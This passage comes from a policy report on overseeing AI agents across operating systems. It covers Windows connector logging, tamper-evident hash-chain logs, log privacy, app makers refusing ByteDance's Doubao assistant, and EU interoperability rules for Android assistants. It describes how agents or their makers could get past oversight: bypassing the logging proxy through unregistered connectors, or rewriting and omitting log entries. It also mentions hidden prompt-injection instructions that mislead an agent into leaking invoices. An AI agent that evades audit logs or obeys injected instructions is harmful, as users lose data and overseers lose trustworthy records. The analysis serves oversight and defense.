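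3. The agent sends its request to the proxy, which identifies the calling program from its process, its publisher's certificate and its package.
4. The proxy checks whether the connector may run in the requested way and whether the user has let this program use it. Windows asks the user the first time and stores the answer in a database.
5. Windows runs the connector under a separate account, and the proxy passes the request to it.
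6. The proxy logs the exchange.

Origin decoded the event that Windows logs when it decides whether a program may use a connector. In Origin's test, the event recorded the calling program, the connector and the outcome, "Allowed". The calling program was WinDbg, the debugger the researchers were using. About two dozen other events cover tool calls, new registrations and similar activity.

The decoded event has no field for Maria's instruction, so it couldn't show whether she had asked for the change. Windows also emits these events through a general tracing system, which normally keeps them only if other software is collecting them. Origin calls this logging more than sufficient, which may be true for a security engineer who wants to know which program contacted which connector.

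Developers can avoid the proxy by not registering their connectors, since an agent can contact an unregistered connector directly. According to Microsoft's developer guide, connectors without a verified package identity are kept out of the registry unless the user turns on the "Reduce protections for agent connectors" setting. This protects the registry's users but doesn't restrict an agent that never uses the registry.

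Microsoft also lets developers register connectors that run in the cloud. If the agent on Maria's laptop used one to reach her calendar, the proxy could log the call, but Windows could not log a call that the agent company's server made directly to the calendar service.

### What Microsoft has delivered

Microsoft wrote in its principles for agents that agents must be able to produce logs and that Windows should be able to verify their actions with a "tamper-evident audit log". A log is tamper-evident if someone can detect later changes to it. The features Microsoft has since described in detail fall short of this.

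| Microsoft's aim | What it has released |
|---|---|
| Audit all connector traffic | A preview from November 2025, off by default and limited to registered connectors |
| Distinguish an agent's actions from its user's | Separate accounts and sessions in previews, with wider support from Entra still to come in October 2026 |
| Let administrators observe agents | Event logs and monitoring services for organisations |
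| Verify actions with a tamper-evident log | Ordinary event logs |

Microsoft (2025) told administrators that they could follow agents' actions with the account and event-log tools they already use. However, a Windows administrator can normally clear an event log. Windows records that someone cleared it, but the deleted entries are lost unless another system has a copy.

When Microsoft released its execution containers in October 2026, only containment was ready. *Microsoft Execution Containers* promised support "soon" for distinguishing agents from users and for monitoring local agents through Agent 365. Microsoft had a reasonable case for releasing containment first, since a container can prevent harm that a log would only record. But *Making Windows the trustworthy OS for agents* (2026) promises separate agent identities only for isolated sessions, not for the lighter containers it recommends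 for coding agents.

Companies can use Agent 365 to supervise other suppliers' agents as well as Microsoft's. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since the service launched in May. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't show how many of those agents were active or how much of their work anyone could review.

On platforms that support it, Agent 365 shows what someone asked an agent to do, what the agent did, which models, tools or other agents it called, and whether it succeeded. That covers most of the seven fields, including part of the authority field. For agents built on another company's platform, however, Agent 365 presumably depends on what that platform reports, so an administrator can see many makers' logs in one place but still relies on the makers for their contents.

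Security teams can also search for local agents and their connections to connectors in Defender, Microsoft's security product. All of this is for organisations.

### What Apple and Google show to users

The records that Apple and Google show ordinary users mostly cover access to data. The iPhone's App Privacy Report lists when apps used the camera, microphone, location or contacts during the past week, and which internet domains they contacted. Android's privacy dashboard has a similar timeline. Either could show that an agent looked at Maria's contacts at 09:04, but not that it moved her meeting.

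Apple's new menu-bar indicator for the Mac helps only if Maria is looking at the screen while it is showing. Android's planned settings page for agents could serve as a record of what they did if Google lists individual actions and keeps them long enough.

Chrome goes further for Google's own agent. The agent lists each step in a work log while the user watches, and she can stop it. This log is probably the most useful of these displays for an ordinary person because it describes steps in a task. But Google makes the agent, the browser and the log, so the log wouldn't settle a dispute between Maria and Google.

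### How to make tampering visible

A hash chain is the usual way to make a log tamper-evident. It uses digests, the short fingerprints on which Certificate Transparency also relies. Suppose that Maria's agent misbehaves and its log has three entries:

1. 09:03, read the supplier's email thread
2. 09:04, opened ten invoices
3. 09:05, moved the meeting to Friday

The logging software computes a digest, h1, of the first entry. It adds h1 to the second entry and computes a digest, h2, of both. Then it adds h2 to the third entry and computes h3. Each digest therefore depends on every entry before it.

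If the agent's maker changes entry two to "opened the calendar", that entry's digest is no longer h2. Entry three still contains h2, so anyone who checks the chain finds a mismatch.

The maker can easily repair this by computing a new h2, putting it in entry three and computing a new h3. The false log is then consistent, and only someone who already holds the original h3 can detect the change. The maker therefore has to send the latest digest to someone else, such as Maria or an auditor, soon after the agent acts. If it sends the digest once a day, it can still rewrite everything since the previous day's digest undetected.

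A digital signature doesn't remove this weakness if the maker holds the signing key. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that an operator with access to both the database and the key in their own system could rewrite the history and sign it again. A customer who had exported an earlier copy could prove that this had happened but couldn't have prevented it.

An action that was never logged is harder to detect. If the software had never written the entry about the invoices, the two remaining entries would form a valid chain, and an outside copy of the last digest would match it. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that a set of records may be incomplete even if each one is valid, and say their own software once got this wrong. They changed it to treat an export as incomplete unless the system can establish otherwise.

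Omissions are less likely if both sides of an interaction sign the record, as Zhou proposes. If the calendar service also keeps a signed receipt for the change, the agent's maker can't leave the change out undetected. It also helps to write the entry before the action goes ahead, which a proxy can do because the request has to wait for the proxy to forward it. Both methods work for a call to a connector, but neither covers an agent that reads a file directly from the disk.

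The added delay is too small to be a serious obstacle. In Zhou's tests, a basic version of the checks took 97 millionths of a second, and the whole system added less than 0.02% overhead to chains of agents that used real language models. Zhou works for a company in this field, but the result is plausible, since a language model takes far longer to produce a sentence. Reliability may be a bigger problem. If an agent may act only after the log accepts an entry, a log failure stops the agent, which then can't move Maria's meeting from Thursday.

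### Why clicks are harder to log

A connector call is easy to record because a proxy can copy the action, target and result straight into the log. The agent names a function, such as "change event", and supplies the meeting and the new date, and the connector returns a result.

With computer use, the operating system receives something like "left click, 812 pixels across and 440 down, in Chrome". What that click means depends on what was on the screen at the time. Moving one meeting might take eight clicks and some typing, and only the last click changes anything. The click doesn't return a result, so the agent has to look at the screen again to check whether the meeting moved.

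The accessibility interface can improve the record by supplying the button's name. "Pressed Save in the window Edit event" is much more informative than a pair of coordinates. But many apps label their buttons badly or not at all, and "Pressed OK" could describe almost any action. The button's name also doesn't show which date the agent entered a few clicks earlier.

Saving a screenshot with every click would give an investigator most of what she needs, but it would also capture everything else on the screen, such as a message from Maria's doctor. Microsoft's agent workspace would reduce this problem because the agent has its own desktop, which can be recorded without including Maria's. The problem remains when an agent works on Maria's own desktop.

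### A record of the user's life

The more Maria delegates to her agent, the more its log reveals about her. After a year it might show whom she writes to, when she sees a doctor, what she buys and how she talks to her bank. It would also contain emails from people who never agreed to have them recorded.

Microsoft has already seen how people react to a comprehensive record on their computers. In May 2024, it announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and makes its contents searchable. Microsoft stored the pictures only on the PC, but it planned to turn the feature on by default on a new class of computers.

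Security researchers found that test versions of Recall stored the text from its screenshots in an unencrypted database. Malware running under the user's account could read it, and one researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool that copied the data. Britain's privacy regulator asked Microsoft to explain its safeguards. In June 2024, Microsoft made Recall optional, added encryption and required users to confirm their identity before opening it. It then postponed the launch, and Recall became generally available in April 2025.

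Some app makers still objected. In May 2025, Signal began using a Windows function meant for copy-protected films to keep its messages out of Recall's screenshots. Brave later blocked Recall from recording its browser. Both were partly protecting people who send messages, since they have no say in whether the recipient has Recall turned on.

Recall is an imperfect comparison, because it recorded everything the user did, whereas an agent log covers only work she delegated, and because the objections came mostly from specialists. But Microsoft had to withdraw and rebuild Recall even though its recordings were meant only for the user and stayed on her machine. A log that her employer or Microsoft could read would be harder to defend, so a compulsory log of screenshots would probably meet at least as much resistance.

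### Who should be able to read it

| Reader | Reason to read the log | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| User | Check, undo or dispute an action | She could delete entries that count against her |
| Employer | Find out what happened to company data | Close surveillance of staff |
| Agent's maker or platform vendor | Fix faults and detect attacks | Use of the data for advertising or new products |
| Independent auditor | Settle a dispute | Exposure of other people's confidential messages |
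| Police | Investigate a crime | One request reveals a large part of someone's life |

Microsoft's principles conflict somewhat with its products. Microsoft states that only the owner an agent acts for should have special access to it, not administrators. Yet Agent 365 can show an employer's administrators what staff asked their agents to do. There may be no formal contradiction if the company owns the agent, but an employee who asks a work agent to book a medical appointment might still see one.

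Keeping the log on Maria's device would limit most of these dangers. The agent's maker couldn't browse it, and the police would have to get her device instead of asking a company for the log. But Maria could delete the log, and so could malware. She could partly solve this by giving an auditor only the latest digest. The auditor would learn nothing about her errands, and if she later produced the log to dispute an order for 500 chairs, the auditor could confirm that nobody had altered it since she handed over the digest.

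A digest of an individual entry can reveal what the entry says if there are only a few possibilities. If an entry can say only "Thursday" or "Friday", anyone can compute both digests and see which one matches. The logging software can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before computing the digest and keeping the number with Maria's copy.

Another option is to store less. When Oswal and Cadeddu's system doesn't recognise an action, it saves only the names of the action's details, such as "recipient" and "attachment", in a database table with no column that could hold their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep. A summary such as "sent one email with ten attachments" would have alerted Maria to the stolen invoices without storing them. It wouldn't have shown where they went, so the recipient's address is worth keeping even in a short record.

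For personal agents, the best arrangement is probably a full log on the user's device, a digest held elsewhere, and disclosure of the relevant entries after an incident. The log should expire, but not too quickly, because an agent's bad payment could go unnoticed for months. An employer has a stronger claim to read routine logs of company accounts, as long as staff know about it and can keep private errands separate.

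### Logging as a condition of access

A vendor could refuse access to any agent whose actions it can't log. Microsoft is closest to doing this for companies. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) describes a preview, announced in November, that marks a PC as noncompliant if it has an unapproved agent and blocks it from company data. An administrator could presumably approve only agents that keep adequate records. Burgerhout notes that Microsoft hadn't explained what counts as an agent, which would matter a lot to anyone trying to avoid the rule.

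Microsoft has less power over Maria's home computer. It could log every call through the registry without help from the agent's developer, but ordinary Windows programs can open her files without a connector, and Microsoft would have to stop that first. Apple is in a better position because macOS already requires apps to get permission before they control other programs or read protected files. Apple could have macOS record each use of those permissions and refuse them to agents that bypassed the record.

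In both cases, the vendor can reliably log only what its own software handles. That includes the program, the time, and the file or connector the program used. It usually doesn't include the instruction that led to the action, which Maria typed into the agent's own window. A vendor could require the agent to report the instruction, but the vendor would then depend on the honesty of the agent's maker, as Apple did with its privacy labels. If Maria chose the meeting in a window belonging to the operating system, the system could record her choice itself, which would give the vendor better evidence.

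## Agents that vendors cannot reach, and other points of control

A rule in Windows or Chrome covers only the agents that use Windows or Chrome. If Maria's agent runs on its maker's server and reschedules her meeting through a connector, Microsoft's requirements for her laptop won't affect the task. Nobody publishes the share of agent activity that works this way, but partial measurements show where the largest gaps are.

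### Where agents run

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks, and most of these platforms act through connectors to a company's customer records. Twelve were chat applications, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. ChatGPT Agent used a browser on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI. Claude Code works in a terminal, often on the programmer's own machine. Only five agents had a browser or the device itself as their main interface. These counts don't show how much people use each product, and they predate Muse and the other personal agents of 2026.

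Businesses seem to run most of their agents on servers. In DataRobot's *The Unmet AI Needs Survey 2026* (2026), 72% of AI leaders deploy agents on a large cloud provider, and 63% require deployment on their organisation's own premises, which usually means company servers rather than staff laptops. DataRobot sells software for running agents in both places, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

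Platform vendors can sometimes control agents that run in the cloud. Hale (2026), in *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities*, reports that customers can now assign an agent its own Cloud PC, a Windows computer in Microsoft's data centre. Microsoft could apply its Windows rules there too, but a customer who dislikes those rules can rent a Linux machine from another company.

### What web traffic can show

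People often cite bot traffic as a sign of how common agents have become. Cloudflare found that automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web pages in early June 2026, according to PPC Land. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026*, using a different measure, puts automated traffic at more than 53% of all web traffic in 2025. The Cloudflare blog post *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) describes passing the 50% mark as a threshold for "agent traffic".

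That description is misleading, because most bots aren't acting for anyone in particular. AI bots made only about 4.2% of page requests in 2025, compared with 47.9% for non-AI bots, according to PPC Land. Many AI bots were only collecting text. Weiss and colleagues themselves report that 52% of requests from the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify were for training AI models.

Traffic data also miss many of the agents that vendors could reach, because an agent in a user's browser usually looks like the user. Staufer and colleagues found six agents that used Chrome-like names and home or local internet addresses. An agent in a data centre is easier to recognise from its address, so web statistics are likely to overstate the remote share of agent activity and can't give vendors the figure they would need.

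### Connectors, open software, old devices and new ones

Twenty of the 30 agents in the index supported the Model Context Protocol, the open standard for connectors. But that doesn't show how often they use it, and there is no good count of how many actions go through connectors rather than clicks.

Linux accounts for only 4.5% of desktops in Galov's figures. That understates its importance here, because programmers use it more than most people do and it is the usual system on cloud servers. Nobody can impose a rule on all versions of Linux at once, or on all the browsers that developers build from Chromium's code. Agents themselves are increasingly open too. Findstack's *AI Agent Adoption Statistics (2026)* (2026) counted 394,000 stars for OpenClaw on the code-sharing site GitHub in November. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure developers' interest, not installations.

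Researchers are also making agents more portable. *WebAgents* (2026) describes a prototype in which an agent is a signed package of instructions, skills and requirements. Software on the user's side, based on OpenClaw, checks the signature, gets authorisation and connects the package to models and tools that the user controls. The researchers ran three different tasks on both local and remote models without changing the packages. The user keeps control of permissions, which a platform vendor might welcome, but the software that enforces them doesn't have to come from a vendor.

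Vendors know that old devices are a gap in enforcement. Galov's figures imply that about 21% of the world's desktops still run Windows 10, so a new rule in Windows 11 wouldn't apply to them.

The last gap is hardware from AI companies. In 2025 OpenAI bought io, a hardware company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive. An AI company that writes the software for its own device is that device's platform vendor, so Apple's permissions have no effect there. No one can estimate the size of this gap until many people use such devices.

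### A simple estimate of coverage

Three shares determine how many agent actions a device rule covers:

- D is the share of actions that take place on devices whose software a platform vendor controls.
- U is the share of those actions that take place on devices with the necessary update.
- M is the share of the remaining actions that use a route the vendor's software mediates, such as a click or a request for a protected file.

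Coverage is D × U × M. As an invented example, suppose the shares are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Of 1,000 actions, 500 happen on a vendor's device (D), 400 of those on an updated device (U), and 360 of those through a mediated route (M). Coverage is 0.36, so the rule does not cover the other 640 actions.

Updating every device would raise coverage to 0.45, and mediating every route would raise it to 0.40. Doing both would raise it only to 0.50, because half of the actions happen elsewhere.

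The result depends heavily on the kind of agent. All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Agent | D | U | M | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed example | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Phone assistant that taps through apps | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Phone assistant that mostly uses connectors from a server | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| Coding agent on a server | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

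The two phone assistants might look identical to Maria, since with either one she speaks to the same phone and her meeting moves to Friday. But a rule for phones covers over four times as many of the first assistant's actions as of the second's. The coding agent does nearly all its work on a remote machine and only occasionally fetches a file from a programmer's laptop. Its M is low because it may fetch the file through the command line.

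U should reflect actions rather than devices. People who use agents heavily probably have newer computers, so Windows 10's share of desktops likely exaggerates the gap. The formula also gives every action the same weight, which is a more serious problem. A rule with 13% coverage could still be valuable if it covered every attempt to read private files on a laptop. But someone who wants to misuse an agent will look for a route the rule doesn't cover, so coverage of harmful actions may be lower than the average.

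### The Doubao phone

App makers can also stop an agent. In China, a phone maker gave an agent almost complete control of the phone, but other companies' apps stopped it.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, previewed its Doubao Phone Assistant on 1 December 2025. Caixin Global (2025) reported that ByteDance wasn't making its own phone and wanted manufacturers to build the assistant into theirs. The first phone to include it was ZTE's Nubia M153, which cost 3,499 yuan, or about $493. Doubao already led China's market for AI apps, with 172 million monthly users, and the first 30,000 phones sold out in a day, according to 虎嗅's *豆包手机与超级App围墙的第二次交锋* (2026). A user could ask for the cheapest pair of a certain shoe, and the assistant would open several shopping apps, compare prices, collect coupons and put the shoes in the basket, leaving only the payment to the user.

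The assistant could do this because ZTE gave it an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets a program send taps to other apps. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* reports that phone makers typically reserve this permission for their own system components. An app normally has to be signed with the manufacturer's secret key to get it, so Android treated the assistant as part of the operating system.

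*China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) explains that China blocks Google's services, so manufacturers there use Android's open-source code with their own app stores. Google Play's ban on autonomous use of the accessibility interface therefore doesn't apply to apps from those stores. Android runs on 69.2% of the world's phones, but many of them wouldn't be covered by a Google rule.

Within days, some owners couldn't log in to WeChat, the app most people in China use for messages and payments. WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing security controls. The trouble spread to some banking apps, the shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay and the game Honor of Kings. Caixin Global (2025) reported that ByteDance responded by switching off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat and then limiting what it could do in financial and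 gaming apps. TechNode (2025) reported that a source familiar with the matter denied some media reports that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives.

The companies behind the apps had real security concerns. Sacks reports that banks couldn't distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's, and that one user found her bank balance visible on other devices where she was logged in to Doubao. Pony Ma, who runs Tencent, WeChat's owner, objected to software that sends recordings of people's screens to the cloud.

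App companies also had money at stake. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, warned that agents threaten apps' advertising revenue by reducing the time people spend in them, according to the university. He suggested that apps could charge agents for access or share revenue with them. 虎嗅 points out that WeChat cooperates with the assistants of Huawei and Xiaomi but not with ByteDance's, and attributes this to ByteDance being a direct competitor. That is probably a large part of the explanation, but the partnerships are also safer for WeChat than an agent that can press any button, because they use an interface through which WeChat chooses what an assistant may do.

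ByteDance tried again in September 2026 with a consumer version of the assistant, a second phone called the NaviX Ultra, and a set of rules, the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). Under SAEP, developers can allow or refuse automation for a whole app, a particular page or a type of action. For the first 30 days, the assistant operated third-party apps only if their developers had agreed. After that, ByteDance would gradually extend automation to apps whose developers hadn't refused it, according to each app's level of risk.

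The waiting period annoyed existing customers. *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (闫, 2026) reports that owners of the first phone lost automated taxi bookings and food orders they had come to rely on. 每日经济新闻 tested the new phone on the day it went on sale and found that the assistant could use ByteDance's own products but couldn't operate WeChat, Taobao or the food-delivery app Meituan (*豆包手机二代”落地*, 2026).

The 30 days ended on 14 October. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) counted 151 refusals, and 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026) counted 155 after that day's updates. Tencent had 66 apps on the longer list, Alibaba 23, Kuaishou 14 and Meituan 11, together almost three-quarters of it. The AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi also refused. The shopping company JD.com, the video site Bilibili and most of the large state banks hadn't refused. 极客公园 suggests that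 companies refused if their apps depended on keeping people inside them, but not if they mainly wanted orders. But some companies may simply not have responded, and treating silence as consent is worrying when the apps missing from the list include some that control cars.

Some Chinese legal scholars think the apps shouldn't have a veto. 闫 quotes Ge Jiangqiu of Fudan University, who argues that an agent merely assists its user or acts for her, so the legal effects belong to her and a second authorisation from the app isn't the right solution. The American appeals court in Amazon v. Perplexity also treated an agent as its user's tool. But neither view obliges an app to work with an agent, and in practice the apps could refuse because they control their own login systems.

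Those systems can penalize people who have done nothing unusual. In late September, Honor of Kings began logging out NaviX Ultra owners. ByteDance said the assistant had not interacted with the game, and 极客公园 reports media tests in which the phone triggered the game's controls even with automation turned off. The cause is unconfirmed, but these owners apparently lost access because of the phone they had bought. Critics of Web Environment Integrity had feared the same outcome on the web.

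SAEP is useful in that ByteDance, which controls the assistant, can enforce an app's refusal, so app developers don't have to guess which taps are automated. ByteDance's list binds only its own assistant, but Apple or Google could offer a similar declaration that covers every agent using their screen-control permissions.

### Who else can refuse an agent

Apps are one of several parties that can stop an agent without the platform vendor's help.

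| Party | What it can refuse | What it can observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Use of its model | The instruction and the model's planned steps | Agents that use other models |
| Cloud host | A machine to run on | The customer and the machine's network use | Agents on personal devices or with another host |
| Website or content network | A request | The request, its address and any signature | Agents that look like ordinary visitors |
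| Payment firm | A payment | The payer, the seller and the amount | Everything except purchases |
| App | A login or a function | Activity inside the app | The same task in a different app |

AI developers know the most about an agent's purpose. The model needs Maria's instruction in order to plan the errand, so its developer could notice an action that doesn't fit the instruction. An operating system usually can't. AI developers are also few, and nearly all the agents in the 2025 index relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But nine of the 30 let customers choose between suppliers, and anyone can run an open model on their own machine, where no developer can refuse a request. The creator of OpenClaw recommends models from MiniMax, a Chinese company, according to Sacks. A strict rule at one AI developer would therefore lead some users to switch to another.

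A cloud host can shut down an agent within minutes by switching off the machine it runs on. The host normally has little reason to look inside that machine, and its customers would object if it did. Hosts are therefore better at responding to complaints than at checking whether an agent stays within its permissions. Microsoft and Google are large hosts as well as platform vendors, so if an agent moves from a customer's device to one of their data centres, they might regain some control over it.

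Content networks, which carry traffic between websites and their visitors, cover much of what operating systems miss. More than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare's network, according to Weiss and colleagues, and Cloudflare handles requests to those sites wherever the agent runs. It also sets defaults, as browser makers do. PPC Land reported that from 15 September 2026, for websites new to its network, Cloudflare would by default block training and agent crawlers on pages with ads but still allow search crawlers. Cloudflare's limits are the opposite of Apple's, since it can easily spot a declared agent in a data centre but may miss an undeclared one in Maria's own browser.

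Refusing bots can also hurt a website. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers lost 23.1% of their monthly visits after asking AI crawlers to stay away. A shop that blocks agents may similarly lose customers to one that allows them.

Payment firms can control very little of what agents do, but that small share carries a lot of the immediate financial risk. PPC Land reports figures from the security company HUMAN showing that 77% of agents' activity on websites in 2025 reached product and search pages, while only 2.3% reached the checkout. A card company could require an agent to identify itself before ordering 500 chairs, wherever the agent runs, without interfering with ordinary browsing. However, it couldn't stop an agent from reading the wrong emails.

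These parties would work better together. An operating system could confirm that Maria approved a purchase, and the payment firm could require that confirmation from every agent, including remote ones. The firm would then need another way to confirm approval from people whose devices can't provide it, or it would lock out many honest customers.

### Would strict device rules push agents to the cloud?

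When a vendor has restricted work on the device, developers have sometimes moved it to servers, as Umeng did with matching iPhone users. An agent company could respond to strict rules on the Mac in the same way, by running its agent remotely. This would be easy for Maria's errand, since her mail and calendar are both online.

A user who switches from an agent on her Mac to one in a remote browser might end up with less protection. On the Mac, she could limit the agent to her calendar and a few folders. A remote browser signed in to her accounts could have access to all her mail, and Apple would have no record of what it read. Her login session would also be stored on somebody else's computer, where one break-in could expose many customers.

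Many agents would probably stay on devices anyway. IDC (2026) argues that sensors and other real-world inputs are on the device, that identity and permissions are often best managed there, and that personalisation often needs local memory. It expects devices to coordinate agents' work and the cloud to do the heavy reasoning. Remote machines also cost money, and websites can more easily recognise and block a visitor from a data centre. In the United States, the Perplexity ruling gives companies a legal reason to keep the connection to a website on the user's device.

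The evidence doesn't show how large the shift would be. Many agents already run in the cloud because they can keep working there after the user closes her laptop. If more moved there after a new device rule, that wouldn't prove the rule caused the move. ByteDance's decision to negotiate with the apps is also limited evidence, because the refusals it faced came from apps, not the phone's maker.

Whether a company moves its agent to a rented computer to avoid a rule probably depends most on how strict the rule is. Signing requests or keeping a short log costs little compared with renting a computer for every user. A ban on operating other apps could make renting worthwhile, unless the vendor also offered a supervised way to do the same work. Vendors can be strictest about data that exists only on the device, because a remote agent can't get that data without a program on the device. For example,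 it can't read the Messages database on Maria's Mac until a program there sends it, and that program first needs Apple's permission.

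## Competition law when the enforcer also sells an agent

Apple decides whether Meta's agent can read the Messages database on Maria's Mac, and Apple is building an agent that would compete with Meta's. A strict permission can protect Maria from a careless agent and also drive customers away from Meta. If Apple holds its own agent to looser rules than Meta's, it is self-preferencing, which means a platform vendor treats its own product better than a rival's. This can affect Maria even if she never uses Muse. Colville argues that competition restrains the companies behind agents only while users can easily switch, and a vendor that writes the permissions can make switching hard.

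### Apple's fourteen steps

Users must complete 14 steps, up from four, before ChatGPT can control a Mac running the test version of macOS 27.3, according to The Straits Times' *Apple is working on AI agent for device control* (2026), a Bloomberg report. In the same week, Apple advertised for a manager to lead work on an assistant that would browse the web, run commands and control apps. Apple has considered launching it as early as the end of 2027. After the report, Meta's shares fell by nearly 2% in late trading and Anthropic's by more than 3%. Some AI companies and users regard the new macOS warnings as an attempt to slow competitors down.

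Their best evidence is how Apple treats Siri. Viticci notes that Apple's new Siri AI can reach as much as an app with Full Disk Access, but its users never go through the permission dialogs. Siri also doesn't appear in the list of apps that have this access. Maria could check that list, remove ChatGPT and Muse, and wrongly conclude that no assistant can read her whole disk.

Viticci still prefers the new system, because rivals can get full access as before and cautious users can now give them less. Apple could also argue that Mac owners already trust it, since its operating system can read every file. That is a fair answer to the worry that a company will misuse the data, but not to the worry about prompt injection. A hidden line in a trade fair invitation might fool Siri as well as ChatGPT, and Maria would lose the invoices either way. A warning about prompt injection should depend on what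 an agent can do, whoever makes it.

The count of 14 steps is limited evidence of the burden on users, because nobody has published how many people give up partway, and a user normally goes through the steps once per app. The burden also falls unevenly on Apple's rivals. Approvals from before the update stay in force, so Muse keeps the users who have already agreed, while a start-up has to take every new customer through the whole procedure. The update, which Apple made after the dispute over Muse, could therefore protect Muse from newer competitors.

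The best-known complaint about a rule for agents, the one against Apple, is also one of the hardest to win. The obvious law to use would be the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts duties on large platforms designated by the European Union, but Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none* lists only Android, iOS, iPadOS and Windows as covered by the relevant duty, not macOS. Under ordinary competition law, a rival would usually have to show that Apple was dominant, which is difficult when it has 16.8% of the world's desktops by Galov's figures.

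### What the European Commission ordered Google to do

The DMA covers Android, and Article 6(7) requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to the operating system features that its own services use. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the law, specified what this means for AI assistants in a decision covering 11 features. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers, explains that about 60% of European mobile users have Android devices and that Google had kept many of the key features almost exclusively for its own assistant, Gemini.

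| Feature | What it lets an assistant do | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Home button or navigation handle | Open on top of whatever is on the screen | Any app |
| Wake word | Respond to the user's voice, even with the screen off | Any app |
| Ambient data | Process live input from the microphone, camera and screen | Any app |
| Android's on-device models | Use models such as Gemini Nano on equal terms | Any app |
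| Its own on-device models | Run them with the same hardware resources as Google's | Any app |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | Any app |
| Centralised app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and agree to share | Google may set conditions |
| Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions based on what the user is doing | Google may set conditions |
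| Structured integration | Use functions that apps publish, such as "schedule a meeting" | Google may set conditions |
| Screen automation | Operate apps in a separate window | Google may set conditions |
| System integration | Change settings such as "do not disturb" | Google may set conditions |

Maria's errand needs structured integration. Google has to make functions of eight of its apps, including Gmail and Calendar, available this way, so a rival assistant could move the meeting and write to the supplier without controlling the screen. If the supplier used an app that published no functions, the assistant could fall back on screen automation, which Google currently reserves for its own services.

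Google must give rivals access as effective as its own, both on Google phones and on other manufacturers' Android phones. It may not add unnecessarily cumbersome settings or extra friction, and it must give rivals any new function of these features when its own services get it. If Google copied Apple's 14 steps, it would have difficulty defending them under these terms unless Gemini's users had to go through them too.

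For the five restricted features, Google may require an assistant to meet objective standards of privacy, security and integrity, but may not add commercial requirements. A developer can apply for certification to Google or an independent certifier, either of which must answer within four weeks. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026) adds that Google's own services must meet the same conditions. Users can also opt out of certification for a particular assistant, so Maria could install one that Google had refused to certify.

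| Deadline | What Google has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft conditions for comment |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final conditions and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Open the features, as part of Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their wake words at once |

The decision is binding but carries no fine. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that this kind of procedure sets out how a company should comply and doesn't judge whether it has complied so far. A week later, in a separate case, the Commission fined Google's parent company €460 million for favouring its own services in search results, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission fined Alphabet EUR 460 million for self-preferencing on Google Search*.

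### Google's security objections

Article 6(7) lets a vendor protect the integrity of its operating system, but only with measures that are duly justified, strictly necessary and proportionate. Suppose Google wants to test assistants and deny screen automation to those that obey hidden instructions. To justify the test, it would have to show that attacks using hidden instructions work and do harm. The test would be strictly necessary if no milder measure, such as asking Maria before each message, protected users well enough. It would be proportionate if the burden on rivals was reasonable given the harm it prevented. A week of testing might well be proportionate, but a two-year audit that only the largest companies could afford probably wouldn't be.

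In August, two Google security executives set out the company's objections in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026). They are most alarmed that Google can't require certification before an app gets continuous access to ambient data from the microphone, camera and screen. They describe this access as hidden, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that rivals must meet the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google. But they are right that it is odd to let Google restrict app data and not ambient data. An app that can read Maria's screen all day will see her mail and her bank balance without needing the restricted permission for app data. Her consent offers little protection because, as Bologa points out, she can't judge whether the assistant's maker will keep what it hears secure. The Commission refused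 to let Google restrict ambient data but left it free to ask again.

Google says the opt-out would help scammers, who already talk people through security settings over the phone. This danger is real, but without the opt-out, a certifier's mistaken or self-interested refusal would keep an assistant's best features from everyone. Google could reduce the danger with a delay or a warning about phone scams, and the Commission would then have to decide whether that was unnecessary friction.

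The executives also say that outside certifiers could approve apps without any oversight by Google. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis that cites the measures paragraph by paragraph, instead describes a system in which Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certifications, appoints the body that hears appeals, and can suspend an assistant on consistent evidence of practices that could seriously and immediately harm users. Both accounts could be accurate if Google chooses the certifiers but has no say in their individual decisions. Even then, Google would keep much more control than its executives suggest.

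Twelve outside security specialists signed Google's post. Several work for companies that test or certify products, such as DEKRA and SGS, so they know the subject well and might also earn fees from a certification scheme. In BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026), researchers and analysts interviewed by CNN agreed that opening operating systems to outside services could be dangerous, but some doubted that privacy was Google's main motive.

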